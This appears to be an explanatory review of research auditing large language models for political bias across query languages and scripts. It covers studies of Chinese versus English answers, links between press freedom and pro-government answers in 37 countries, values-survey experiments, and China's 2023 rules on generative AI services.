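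The models' responses also seemed to reflect an expectation about users who gave no identity. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer such a user wanted to hear, 75% of the time the models chose the one Democrats prefer. A model's description of its own reasoning may be wrong, but these responses are consistent with the other results.

A model may answer differently across languages because it infers who the user is from the language of the prompt. Auditors can test this by stating the same identity in every language, for example a student from Taipei or a teacher from Beijing. If the answers no longer differ, the model was probably responding to the presumed user. The differences could still do harm, because people who write in Chinese without introducing themselves would still get them.

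Refusals can distort the comparison too. If a model declines the most sensitive questions in Chinese and answers them critically in English, leaving out the refusals makes the Chinese answers look milder or the gap look smaller than it is. Auditors should report refusals separately and repeat the analysis without any question the model refused in either language. Amayuelas and colleagues went further. If any of their 11 models refused a topic in a given language, they dropped that topic in that language for all 11. The language effect remained. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, leaving out the refusals and rescaling the other shares lowers the JSD only from 0.053 to 0.047, so most of the difference comes from the texts the model did write.

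## The same questions asked in Chinese and English

In 2024, Di Zhou and Yinxian Zhang published *Political biases and inconsistencies in bilingual GPT models*, an early comparison of ChatGPT's answers in Chinese and English. They found that GPT models were more lenient toward a country when answering in its main language, and that the Chinese and English answers differed more on China than on the United States. Lim and Röttger point out that the study tested only GPT models, and that its few hundred questions came from governments' human rights reports and were all phrased similarly. Later audits cover more models and more kinds of question, but most published figures still describe models from 2023 to 2025.

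### GPT and Claude in 2023 and 2024

In the human audit by Waight and colleagues, research assistants judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time but showed no such tendency on other subjects. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in November 2023, and the research assistants compared them in March and April 2024. The researchers had publicly registered their design in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

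They then ran a larger audit with model judges, using the 828 questions from their training experiment, 144 of which are about China. The ranges in the table come from applying the usual win-rate formula to 144 questions.

| Model | Date of audit | Chinese answer more favourable to China | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | 68.8% | 61% to 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2024 | 72.6% | 65% to 80% |
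| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 84.0% | 78% to 90% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 88.2% | 83% to 93% |

Waight and colleagues note that the effect is stronger in each developer's larger model. The difference between the two Claude models is too big to be chance, and the difference between the two GPT models probably is too. But two pairs are weak evidence that the effect generally grows with model size, especially as GPT-4o is also newer than GPT-3.5 and was trained differently. If it does, one reason may be that larger models memorise more of their training text. Another may be that they write more detailed answers, which would give a judge more information to assess.

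The judges showed no clear preference for the Chinese answers about Britain and the United States, so these models weren't simply more polite about every government in Chinese. The judges chose the Chinese answers about Russia and North Korea between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time, depending on the model. Both governments are on good terms with Beijing, and gentle coverage of them in Chinese state media could have produced this pattern, as could independent Chinese writers who are friendlier to Russia than English-speaking ones.

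### Questions from real users

In September 2024 the researchers repeated the audit with questions that people had actually typed. They took 822 from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu, two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

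The users wrote these questions in Chinese, so the English versions are always translations, and some of the phrasing comes from official language. One WildChat user, for example, asked about the significance of advancing the nation's "great rejuvenation" through "Chinese-style modernization". Both phrases are Party slogans. In Chinese they may prompt a model to continue in the same style, while the English translation is less familiar and may have a weaker effect. Many WildChat users also want help with a school essay or a work document, for which they may need an official tone. Users still encounter the gap, but part of it may come from the genre of the request.

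The questions also came from fewer people than their number suggests. The wider set of 21,557 Chinese WildChat conversations that contained political keywords came from only 5,723 users.

### The rerun on newer models

The study was in review for almost a year and a half, and by the time it appeared, the companies had essentially retired the models it covered. The scholars say in Good Authority that they repeated the audits for this reason. For *Model Audit*, they put the 828 questions to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and 4.3, and DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro. All nine models answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

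The direction of the effect has therefore stayed the same through at least two years of new models, from four American developers and one Chinese one. It is harder to tell whether the effect has grown, because the researchers changed the scoring. Six language models instead of one now judge each pair of answers by vote, and four of the six are also among the nine models being tested. Google Translate now translates the answers instead of a language model.

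The rerun also handled refusals differently. In the original audit, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. The rerun leaves out every question that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in at least one language and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5%, often on the grounds that they should not comment on other countries' leaders. If a model refuses more often in Chinese, leaving out these questions is enough to raise its Chinese win rate.

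A companion analysis, *Cross-Model Audit*, also compares the models with one another, so that a model favourable to China in both languages does not look neutral. The researchers treated each combination of model and language as a separate competitor, 18 in all, and used the *Bradley-Terry* method, which also underlies some rankings of sports teams. It gives each competitor a strength s, so that:

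p(judge picks answer i over answer j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Some comparisons were between a model's Chinese and English answers, and others were between two models' answers in the same language. Together they place all 18 competitors (nine models in two languages) on one scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers had a 59% win rate against its English ones, which makes them only about 1.4 times as strong (0.59 / 0.41). But on the common scale, it was the most favourable to China of the nine models in both languages.

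### Writing tasks on sixty issues

Lim and Röttger sorted each text into a category, which shows the size of the effect better than a win rate can. Their March 2026 study tested two American models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3, all from 2024 and 2025.

To choose the issues, they collected 6,382 American news articles about China and 6,992 Chinese ones about the United States, and grouped them by subject. They picked 30 issues from each set, such as China's control over Tibet and the American approach to gun violence. They then inserted each issue into 100 templates taken from realistic requests, such as for a letter to a boss, the plot of a novel or the outline of a report. With three ways of framing each issue and two languages, this came to 36,000 prompts for each model.

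On issues about China, a much larger share of texts was entirely favourable in Chinese than in English. The share rose from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese for DeepSeek-V3, from 6.3% to 29.5% for Qwen-3, from 6.0% to 22.1% for GPT-4o-mini and from 7.0% to 16.7% for Llama 3.3. The table gives a broader measure, calculated from the published shares. It is the percentage of texts that are mostly or entirely favourable, minus the percentage that are mostly or entirely critical.

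| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen-3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

In English, all four models, including the two Chinese ones, wrote more texts critical of China than favourable to it. In Chinese, three wrote more favourable texts than critical ones, and Llama became less critical. The shift is large, but between 43% and 58% of the texts about China were neutral for every model in both languages, so many users would get a balanced text either way. This is compatible with win rates above 80%, since a judge who must choose between two balanced texts can pick the one in Chinese for a single warmer sentence.

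The large number of prompts makes the results look more certain than they are. Each figure in the table is based on 9,000 texts, so even tiny differences are statistically significant, but those texts cover only 30 issues. A different choice of issues could change the figures noticeably.

### General warmth or a view of China

GPT-4o-mini also wrote more favourably about the United States in Chinese than in English. The share of entirely favourable texts on American issues rose from 10.2% to 18.5%. This suggests that part of the shift on China comes from a generally more favourable tone in Chinese. If the change on American issues measures that tone, the tone accounts for about a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's shift on China (7.4 of 35.6 points) and more than a quarter of Llama's (4.9 of 17.2).

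GPT-4o-mini wrote more entirely favourable texts on American issues in Chinese than in English, while the share of mostly favourable ones fell from 11.9% in English to 8.6% in Chinese. Part of the increase in entirely favourable texts apparently came from the model praising the same things with fewer reservations.

Even a fifth may be too high, because several of the American issues also involve China. The five issues where GPT-4o-mini's answers differed most between the two languages include Chinese and Russian cooperation against the United States, panda diplomacy, and the revival of summits between China, Japan and South Korea. Favourable texts on these subjects count as favourable on American issues, although they may reflect a favourable view of China. A cleaner control would use issues that don't involve China, such as American gun policy or a dispute between two South American countries.

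Like DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-3 was more critical of the United States in Chinese. The critical share of its texts on American issues was 19.0% in English and 30.4% in Chinese. A generally warmer tone in Chinese therefore can't explain the Chinese models' results. The differences were largest on subjects where the two governments are in direct conflict, including Taiwan, Hong Kong and the South China Sea.

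Translation may have widened the gap on some issues. The English prompts use the neutral phrase "Xi Jinping's approach to governance", while the Chinese version, 习近平的治国之道, is closer to "Xi Jinping's art of statecraft" and sounds more elevated. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts on this issue in English and mostly supportive ones in Chinese. Similarly, the Chinese prompts translate China's "approach" to COVID-19 as 举措, a word for measures or initiatives that often appears in official announcements. Both issues are among the five with the largest language gaps for GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Qwen-3.

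This can't be the whole explanation, because other translations are plain. The Chinese phrase for the treatment of Uyghurs, for example, is no more flattering than the English, yet that issue had one of DeepSeek-V3's five largest gaps.

Bladon and Bent found no reliable language effect in their invented disputes, as one would expect if the gap came mainly from training text. But their models were also smaller and their answer format was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

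### Answers to values surveys

A model's answers might also reflect different values in Chinese and English on subjects other than political systems. Han and Liu tested this with the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as migration, trust and happiness. They put its questions to four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek Chat v3) in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese.

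On most questions, the language made little difference, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a model's English and Chinese answers was close to zero. But every model had a minority of questions on which its answers changed considerably. The researchers also plotted each model's answers in each language as a point on a map, with similar sets of answers close together. The points grouped more by language than by developer, so a Chinese model's English answers were generally closer to an American model's English answers than to its own Chinese ones, and the same was true of the American model.

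The models disagreed most on whether free elections are an essential characteristic of democracy, and least on a factual question about what Amnesty International works on. The election question resembles those in the political audits, which suggests that the survey's many uncontroversial items may hide larger differences on a few political ones.

Han and Liu also placed the answers on a single scale from liberal to conservative, using *item response theory*, a method that psychologists and political scientists use to combine many questions into one score. For a question with ordered answers, the model is:

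p(answer is k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

Here θ is the respondent's position, with higher values more conservative. The number a measures how sharply the question separates liberals from conservatives, and bₖ is the position at which a respondent has a 50% chance of giving an answer of k or higher. Unlike a simple average, the resulting estimate of θ gives little weight to questions that liberals and conservatives answer alike.

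The researchers then added a short persuasive text before some questions and measured how far θ moved. One liberal text described the economic benefits of immigration, and a conservative one reported public concern about immigration in western Europe. The conservative texts moved θ furthest in English and hardly at all in simplified Chinese. The liberal texts moved it furthest in simplified Chinese and very little in English. For both kinds of text, the effect in traditional Chinese fell in between.

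One possible reason is that the English answers were already more liberal, so a liberal text could change them less. Whatever the cause, giving a model background material such as a news article before asking its opinion may influence the answer in one language but not the other.

Even so, asking a model questions in a language doesn't make it answer like that language's speakers. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave the World Values Survey and a questionnaire on moral beliefs to ten Chinese and ten American models, and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced this lean toward American answers only slightly.

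This is compatible with the finding that language matters more than the choice of model, because the two studies compare the effect of language with different things. Han and Liu compared models with one another, and the effect of language can be larger than the differences between models while remaining small beside the gap between the American and Chinese public. Their comparison with survey respondents also suggests this, since the models' positions were clearly separate from people's in all three language versions.

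The results are also relevant to the complaint that models bring foreign values into their Chinese answers. Those answers can be more favorable to the Party and still closer to American opinion on morality and family life, because these attitudes come from different parts of the training text and different stages of tuning. Chinese critics who object to American values and liberal critics who object to state influence could therefore both be right about the same model.

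Cultural differences might also explain the political gap. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that these differences, as well as developers' choices, shape what models write, citing Lu, Song and Zhang's *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025). For example, Chinese writers might be more reserved about criticising any leader, even without censorship. Comparing answers in Chinese and English can't separate such habits from state control, because both change with the language.

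### Simplified and traditional characters

Comparing the two Chinese scripts helps separate the effect of Chinese-language culture from that of Beijing's control of the press. The language is nearly the same in both, but much of the writing in traditional characters comes from Taiwan, where Beijing doesn't control the press. If Chinese-language culture in general made models' answers more favorable to the Communist Party, the script should make little difference.

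The largest direct test is *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025), by Huang, Lin and colleagues, most of whom work at Taiwan AI Labs, a research organisation in Taipei. They used a model to turn each of a set of Taiwanese news stories into a general question without names, places or dates. A report about layoffs at a factory, for example, would become a question about the social effects of companies cutting staff. They put 1,200 of these questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English.

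GPT-4o then scored the 7,200 answers for Chinese state propaganda on five criteria, including slogans, selective use of sources and the treatment of dissent. It also scored them for hostility toward the United States. The table gives the share of answers it flagged.

| Version of the question | Propaganda, DeepSeek-R1 | Propaganda, o3-mini-high | Anti-US, DeepSeek-R1 | Anti-US, o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
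| Simplified Chinese | 6.83% | 4.83% | 5.00% | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.42% | 1.58% | 2.42% | 0% |
| English | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.42% | 0% |

For both models, the propaganda rate in simplified characters was about three times the rate in traditional ones. The script mattered more than the developer, since the American model's rate in simplified Chinese was twice the Chinese model's rate in traditional Chinese. The difference between the models, which Huang and colleagues emphasise, is modest for propaganda, and in traditional Chinese (29 flagged answers against 19) it could be chance. The models differed more clearly in hostility toward the United States, which appeared only in DeepSeek-R1.

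The overall rates are low because most of the questions had little to do with politics. On international relations, the rate in simplified Chinese reached 23.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 16.7% for o3-mini-high. But both models also had a rate of 8.3% on travel, where the flagged answers tended to mention Chinese achievements or policies in a flattering way. In one example, the question contained five official Chinese terms. DeepSeek-R1 added 13 more when answering in simplified Chinese and nine in traditional Chinese, while o3-mini-high added two in each.

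The word "propaganda" is rather strong for what the test measured. A score of 1 out of 3 on any of the five criteria was enough for the label, so an answer that used a favourable Chinese example could qualify. One human annotator checked a sample and agreed with 80% of the propaganda labels for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% of those for o3-mini-high.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4o could apparently see which script each answer used. It may associate simplified characters with the mainland and judge the same sentence more harshly in them. The researchers could easily test this by using software to convert every answer into one script before scoring, which would barely change the wording. DeepSeek-R1 also answered some questions written in traditional characters in simplified ones. Huang and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its rates. If it did so mainly for the traditional-character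 questions, the true difference between the scripts is larger than the table shows.

Their result agrees with the Uyghur example from Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, in which ChatGPT described camps and surveillance only in traditional characters, but Han and Liu found almost no difference between the scripts. This is probably because most of the survey questions concern values that don't necessarily divide Taiwanese and mainland writers along political lines, and the mainland version omits some sensitive questions. An effect that changes a few answers in a hundred, mainly about politics, would also be hard to see in a chart of 260 questions.

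These studies suggest that the gap between the scripts exists, but only on certain subjects. That pattern fits an explanation based on who wrote the training text better than one based on Chinese culture or grammar. It doesn't prove that the state is responsible, since mainland and Taiwanese writers would disagree about China even without censorship. The script could also affect the model's answers by indicating where the user lives.

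Writing in traditional characters does not give users a model trained mainly on Taiwanese text, either. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) tested whether models choose the right regional word for everyday things. A model asked in traditional characters to name a spiky yellow tropical fruit might answer *boluo*, the mainland word for pineapple, instead of *fengli*, the usual word in Taiwan. Models made this kind of mistake more often in traditional than in simplified Chinese. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, OpenAI's models improved in simplified Chinese but not in traditional, so the gap widened. A likely reason is that Taiwanese terms are scarce in the training text. Only Breeze, a model designed for traditional Chinese, did about equally well in both scripts.

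Models that use mainland words for fruit may also repeat mainland descriptions of politics when they have too little Taiwanese text on a subject. That could explain why propaganda rates were lower in traditional Chinese than in simplified, but still well above those in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that 15 of 17 models took inconsistent positions on Taiwan's sovereignty when asked in traditional Chinese and in English.

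## Audits across many languages and countries

If state control of the press helps explain why models answer more favourably about China in Chinese, a similar gap should appear for other countries with controlled media and shrink where the press is free. Testing this means comparing many countries. Early research on models' opinions focused mostly on the United States. Santurkar's group, for example, compared models with 60 American demographic groups. Durmus and colleagues then extended the research worldwide in *Towards measuring the representation of subjective global opinions in language models* (2023), as Amayuelas and colleagues recount. More recent audits also vary the query language, and their findings differ on how much it matters.

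### Press freedom in 37 countries

Waight and colleagues ran the most direct test in January and February 2025, on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. They included only countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that they could link each language to one government. Turkish text about Turkey's government comes mostly from Turkey, but Spanish text about Cuba comes from newspapers in Spain and Mexico as well as Cuban state media, and a model's Spanish answer may draw on all of them.

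The language also had to appear in Common Crawl, and GPT-4o had to handle it well. To test GPT-4o, the researchers had it translate 108 questions into each language and back, then measured how close the results were to the originals. This left 37 countries, which do not include Russia, China, or any Spanish-speaking or Arabic-speaking country.

The researchers measured press freedom by averaging each country's 2022 and 2023 scores on a 0-to-100 index from Reporters Without Borders, a group that campaigns for journalists. Six of the 37 countries fell into the worst category (India, Vietnam, Turkey, Tajikistan, Pakistan and Turkmenistan) and six into the best (Sweden, Estonia, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Lithuania).

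Each model answered 4,941 questions, about 134 per country, once in English and once in the national language. The questions followed the templates of the Chinese audit and were about the country itself, its institutions and its leaders. A model then judged which of the two answers was more favorable to the country.

The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the answer in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between the languages, while the GPT models tended to be somewhat less favourable in the national language than in English. Waight and colleagues note that competition between news outlets can generate demand for more negative news, which would fit the GPT result.

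The results for single countries are imprecise. With 134 questions, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points, so a small difference between two countries next to each other on the chart means little. The leader questions covered two opposition figures as well as two from the government, where GPT-4o could name them. Opposition figures account for about an eighth of the questions in a typical country, and a warm answer about one of them is not really pro-government. Including them probably makes the pattern a little less clear, but the trend also held for different types of question.

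### Placebo countries and other checks

To check whether the models were just more polite in some languages, the researchers added 30 questions in each language about two "placebo" countries, the United States and China. Answers about the United States were generally no warmer in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

China was a partial exception, because models did favour it somewhat in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Those countries' media may cover the Chinese government less critically than English-language media do. That would still be an effect of the press, but a government's influence on the text would then also affect how other countries are portrayed.

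The gap could also come from using English as the baseline, since people writing in English may be especially harsh about authoritarian governments. The researchers therefore repeated the audit with 30% of the questions, using Spanish and then Chinese as the baseline. Chinese is a harder test because Chinese state media often defend other authoritarian governments, which should narrow the gap. The pattern held in every case except Claude Sonnet with the Chinese baseline.

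A reviewer of the study pointed out that governments also differ in their ability to control online content. In response, the researchers tried five measures from V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems, including how often a government blocks websites and how coherent a political doctrine the media deliver. Most measures gave similar results. The relationship was weaker for a government's technical capacity to censor the internet. This is expected, because a country such as Haiti can have limited press freedom despite having little capacity to censor.

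### The rerun and the limits of a correlation

Waight and colleagues have since repeated the audit on current models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and how much the models' answers in the national language favour the government was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect downward line. A linear fit to press freedom accounts for about 79% of the variation between countries. Treating the countries as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.94 to −0.80 for the correlation.

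That correlation is strong, but it does not measure the size of the language gap. A correlation of −0.89 could come from win rates that fall from 90% in the least free country to 45% in the freest, or from 55% to 50%.

The correlation also cannot show that press control causes the gap, because countries with a controlled press differ from others in other ways. They are often poorer and less democratic, and people there may write more respectfully about leaders even without censorship. Developers may also have tuned their models less thoroughly in some of these languages. The amount of available text is a less likely explanation, because Estonian and Icelandic are small languages too, and their countries have a relatively free press.

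The 70% condition requires most speakers of a language to live in the country, but most of the country's political news can still be in other languages. Afrikaans represents South Africa in the audit, although most South Africans speak another language at home. Hindi represents India, where a large English-language press also covers politics and may shape the English answers used as the baseline. For such countries, a national press-freedom score is a poor guide to the text a model was trained on in the chosen language.

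Waight and colleagues describe the result as correlational and rely on their Chinese experiments for evidence of the mechanism. For the other 37 languages, they did not search training text for state media or train a model on it. Researchers could run a stronger test using a country whose press has recently become less free. They could train the same model on text from before and after the change, and check whether its answers in that language become more favourable while its English answers stay the same.

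### Where a model's neutral text falls

Amayuelas and colleagues studied the broader question of whether the query language changes how models write about general political topics, rather than about a particular government. They tested 11 models from five countries in 16 languages on 14 topics, including democracy, immigration and public transport. Each of the 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic is a *cell*. In every cell, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request, for a total of about 74,000 passages. One prompt, for example, asked for a news article about climate change that focused on mitigation and supported environmental policies.

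The *neutral point* is where the neutral passages fall between the model's own arguments for and against. To find it, the researchers turned each passage into a list of numbers, x, that represents its meaning. For each cell, they then fitted a simple classifier that finds weights β to separate the ten passages for the position from the ten against. It gives a neutral passage the score:

s(x) = 2 / (1 + exp(−x · β)) − 1

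A score near +1 means the passage resembles the case for the position, and a score near −1 means it resembles the case against. The researchers calculated scores with three programs for representing text, put them on a common scale and averaged them. No passage needed translation, because the classifier compares each neutral passage only with text that the same model wrote in the same language.

They then split the variance of the scores by source. The table groups their estimates.

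| Source of variation | Share of all variance | Share of the systematic part |
|---|---|---|
| Language, across all topics | 1.0% | 8% |
| Language, differing by topic | 6.4% | 54% |
| Topic | 3.1% | 26% |
| Everything involving the model | 1.4% | 12% |
| Differences among prompts within a cell | 88.0% | not included |

Language accounts for 62% of the systematic variance and the model for 12%. But the systematic part is only 12% of all variance, so language explains about 7.4% of the total. A user who rewords a neutral request will usually see a bigger change than one who switches language. Even the average of ten neutral passages is noisy, because averaging reduces the remaining 88% of the variance to 8.8%, still slightly more than the share due to language. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore draw their conclusions from averages over many cells.

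### No fixed lean for any language

Most of the language effect depends on the topic. On public transport, neutral text was 1.2 units closer to the case for the position in Chinese than in Portuguese, and the direction was the same in all 11 models. On most other topics, the gap between these two languages was smaller or reversed. The widest gap, 1.67 units, was between Arabic and Japanese on democracy, with the Arabic text closer to the case for democratic governance. A developer therefore could not correct for the language effect by shifting all of a language's answers in one direction.

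Chinese was close to the average language on democracy (+0.05), while English was well above it (+0.52). Chinese was furthest above average on public transport and education, and furthest below on the military and immigration. There is no obvious pro-government pattern in these figures, but the prompts did not ask about China's government.

The models largely shared the same pattern. Each model's results by language and topic had a mean correlation of 0.61 with the average of the other ten, and the researchers estimate that this would be about 0.9 without sampling noise. Similar training text could explain this agreement between competing developers' models, but so could the prompts, since every model received the same translations. A phrase that sounds more approving in Thai than in English would affect all of them. Swapping synonyms within a language also moved the neutral point, though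 less than changing the language did.

The differences did not clearly follow cultural values. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the neutral points with answers to the World Values Survey on 11 topics, and no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They also grouped languages with similar results and compared the groups with the "civilizations" that the political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed in 1996. The match was no better than chance. Spanish and Russian had the most similar results, and Greek and Chinese were also among the closest pairs. With only 16 languages, these tests could easily miss a moderate relationship with cultural values.

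Human readers agreed only moderately with the classifier. Three people rated neutral passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian, but nobody rated the Chinese passages. For single passages, the human ratings correlated with the classifier's scores at 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between the two people who rated English. For topic averages, the correlation with the scores rose to between 0.51 and 0.77.

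### What the neutral point can miss

The neutral point could be the same in two languages even if a model favoured a government more in one of them. Suppose a judge scores texts about a government from −10 for hostile to +10 for flattering. In English, the model's case against the government scores −4, its neutral text 0 and its case for the government +4. In Chinese, the three texts score −1, +3 and +7. The neutral text is halfway between the two arguments in both languages, so the neutral point is the same. But each Chinese text scores three points higher than its English counterpart, so a judge comparing the two neutral texts would find the Chinese one more favourable.

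Waight and colleagues' method would detect this shift but could not show whether the model's own standard of balance had changed. The two methods measure different things, so it would be useful to apply both to the same passages.

How much the choice of model matters also depends on the measure. Amayuelas and colleagues checked separately whether models helped equally with paired requests for and against a position. A model acting as judge rated 14.5% of the pairs as unequal, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change, and the supporting side received more help about 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. However, the share of equal pairs ranged from 69.2% for Aya Expanse 32B, from the Canadian company Cohere, to 99.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers conclude that switching models does not remove the imbalance, but Gemini showed almost none. Gemini was also the judge, though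 a comparison with two other judges found no sign that it favoured its own answers.

### Political figures and the developer's country

The developer's country may matter more when models describe particular people, because descriptions of presidents and dissidents leave more room for national loyalties than text about bus fares does. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2026) prompted models in six languages to describe political figures. They found ideological differences both between the regions where developers are based and between query languages.

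Loaiza (2025) reports a similar home advantage when models rate press freedom. The six models tested generally scored countries lower than a human benchmark did, with the largest gaps where the press is freest. Five of the six rated their home country between 7% and 260% more favorably than this pattern would predict. These models would therefore have been a poor substitute for the expert index that Waight and colleagues used.

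Russian and Ukrainian offer a sharper comparison because the languages are closely related but Russia and Ukraine are at war. In *The silence of the LLMs* (2025), Urman and Makhortykh asked ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Bing Chat about politicians and political issues in Russian, Ukrainian and English. The chatbots differed considerably in how often they withheld information or made false claims. These differences may not come from training text, since a developer can also make a chatbot refuse more political questions in one language.

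### Political quizzes in many languages

Audits with the political compass quiz usually find language differences too. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the quiz to seven downloadable models in 14 languages, using 11 versions of the instructions. Chinese was not one of the languages. In every model, both economic and social scores differed significantly between languages. English answers were usually among the most left-wing and libertarian, while Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian answers often departed from the general pattern.

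The number of significant differences can mislead, however. Of the 91 possible pairs among the fourteen languages, 28 differed significantly on the social scale in the smaller Aya Expanse model and 53 in the larger one, even though nearly all the languages clustered tightly in the larger model. A likely reason is that the larger model answered more consistently when the instructions changed, which makes even small gaps between languages statistically significant.

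*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) gives an average stance for each language over 62 statements, with zero as neutral. Portuguese scored −2.49 and Persian −2.17, both clearly different from zero, but the ranges for Spanish, French, Russian, Japanese and several others included zero. English scored −1.10, with a range from −2.07 to −0.04, and Spanish −0.03, with a range from −0.97 to 0.86. These two ranges overlap heavily, so the results don't show that English has a lean and Spanish does not. Comparing the English and Spanish answers to each statement would be a better test.

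The direction of a language effect can also depend on the model. In *Large Means Left*, models answered a German voting-advice quiz in German and English, and language had the opposite effect in the Llama 3 models from its effect in Llama 2. This is harder to reconcile with the shared pattern that Amayuelas and colleagues found, although that study used newer models and had them write whole passages.

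### Two studies with little or no effect

Weeber and colleagues found almost no differences between English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, even before they tuned their models toward left-wing or right-wing views.

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, included Chinese and also found that changing the language had little effect. They collected 109 historical events, such as the Opium Wars and the Korean War, in which two of four countries (Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States) held opposing views. They gave four models a neutral description of each event and both countries' views, without saying whose they were, and asked the models to choose one view, call both equally correct or call both wrong. Repeating the test in Russian, French and simplified Chinese produced only marginal differences from English.

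Their detailed results for the 14 events between the United States and China are less uniform. The table shows the published percentages as numbers of events.

| Model | American view, in English | American view, in Chinese | Chinese view, in English | Chinese view, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| GigaChat-Max (Russian) | 10 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
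| Qwen2.5 72B | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 78.6% of the time in English and 57.1% in Chinese, a difference of only three events. Even if all three changes went the same way, chance would produce such a result a quarter of the time. Qwen, a Chinese model, chose the American view more often in Chinese than in English. On the 19 events between Britain and China, only GPT-4o-mini chose the Chinese view more often in Chinese, and the difference was one event. The data therefore fit a small language effect about as well as they fit no effect.

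Telling the models in English to answer as a "Chinese patriot" made them choose the Chinese view for at least 13 of the 14 American–Chinese events, so the test could detect a large change. Asking in Chinese clearly did not have the same effect.

### Why the results may differ

The topics the models were asked about are probably part of the answer. State media write constantly about their own country's leaders and institutions, so if training text is the cause, the gap should be largest on those subjects. They have less reason to take a distinctive position on public transport, and encyclopedias in every language may describe a nineteenth-century dispute in much the same terms.

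The amount of information in the prompt may also matter. Salnikov and colleagues gave the models both sides of each dispute, so the models could compare two texts without drawing much on what they had learned in the prompt's language. A question such as whether a country's elections are fair supplies no arguments, so the model has to find its own. This difference could help explain why Bladon and Bent, who described each invented dispute in the prompt, found no reliable language effect. It does not explain every case, because short multiple-choice questions can show a language effect too. In *This Land is Your, My Land* (2024), Li, Haider and Callison-Burch found that models' answers about which country owns a disputed territory changed with the language.

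Most text in the five languages Weeber and colleagues studied comes from countries with a fairly free press. Waight and colleagues' account would predict little pro-government bias in any of these languages, so the absence of a gap does not count against it. A similar result for Turkish, Vietnamese and Urdu, on questions about the governments of countries where they are spoken, would be evidence against the account.

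Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same models three sets of questions in Turkish, Swedish and English: about the Turkish and Swedish governments, about historical disputes involving either country, and about general topics such as transport. Half the prompts would include arguments from both sides. If press control is the main cause, the gap should be largest in Turkish answers about Turkey's government when the prompt supplies no arguments, and small or absent in Swedish answers about Sweden's government.

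## Audits of models developed in China

A state-controlled press can influence any model trained on its text, wherever the developer is based. Developers in China must also follow rules on what their models may answer. Several groups have compared their models with foreign ones to find out whether these rules add further bias.

### What Chinese law requires

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued its Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the measures as an extension of China's older system of online censorship. Under that system, companies remove forbidden content themselves, and the regulator can fine or close those that fail to.

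Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's list of virtues for the nation, society and individuals. It forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, undermines social stability or harms the nation's image. The ban on harming the nation's image seems broad enough to cover accurate criticism.

Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they open to the public. Developers must also use lawful training data, screen out illegal answers and retrain models that produce them. The Measures exempt developers that offer no service to the public in China, but a company that runs a chatbot there may see little reason to train a separate model for foreign users.

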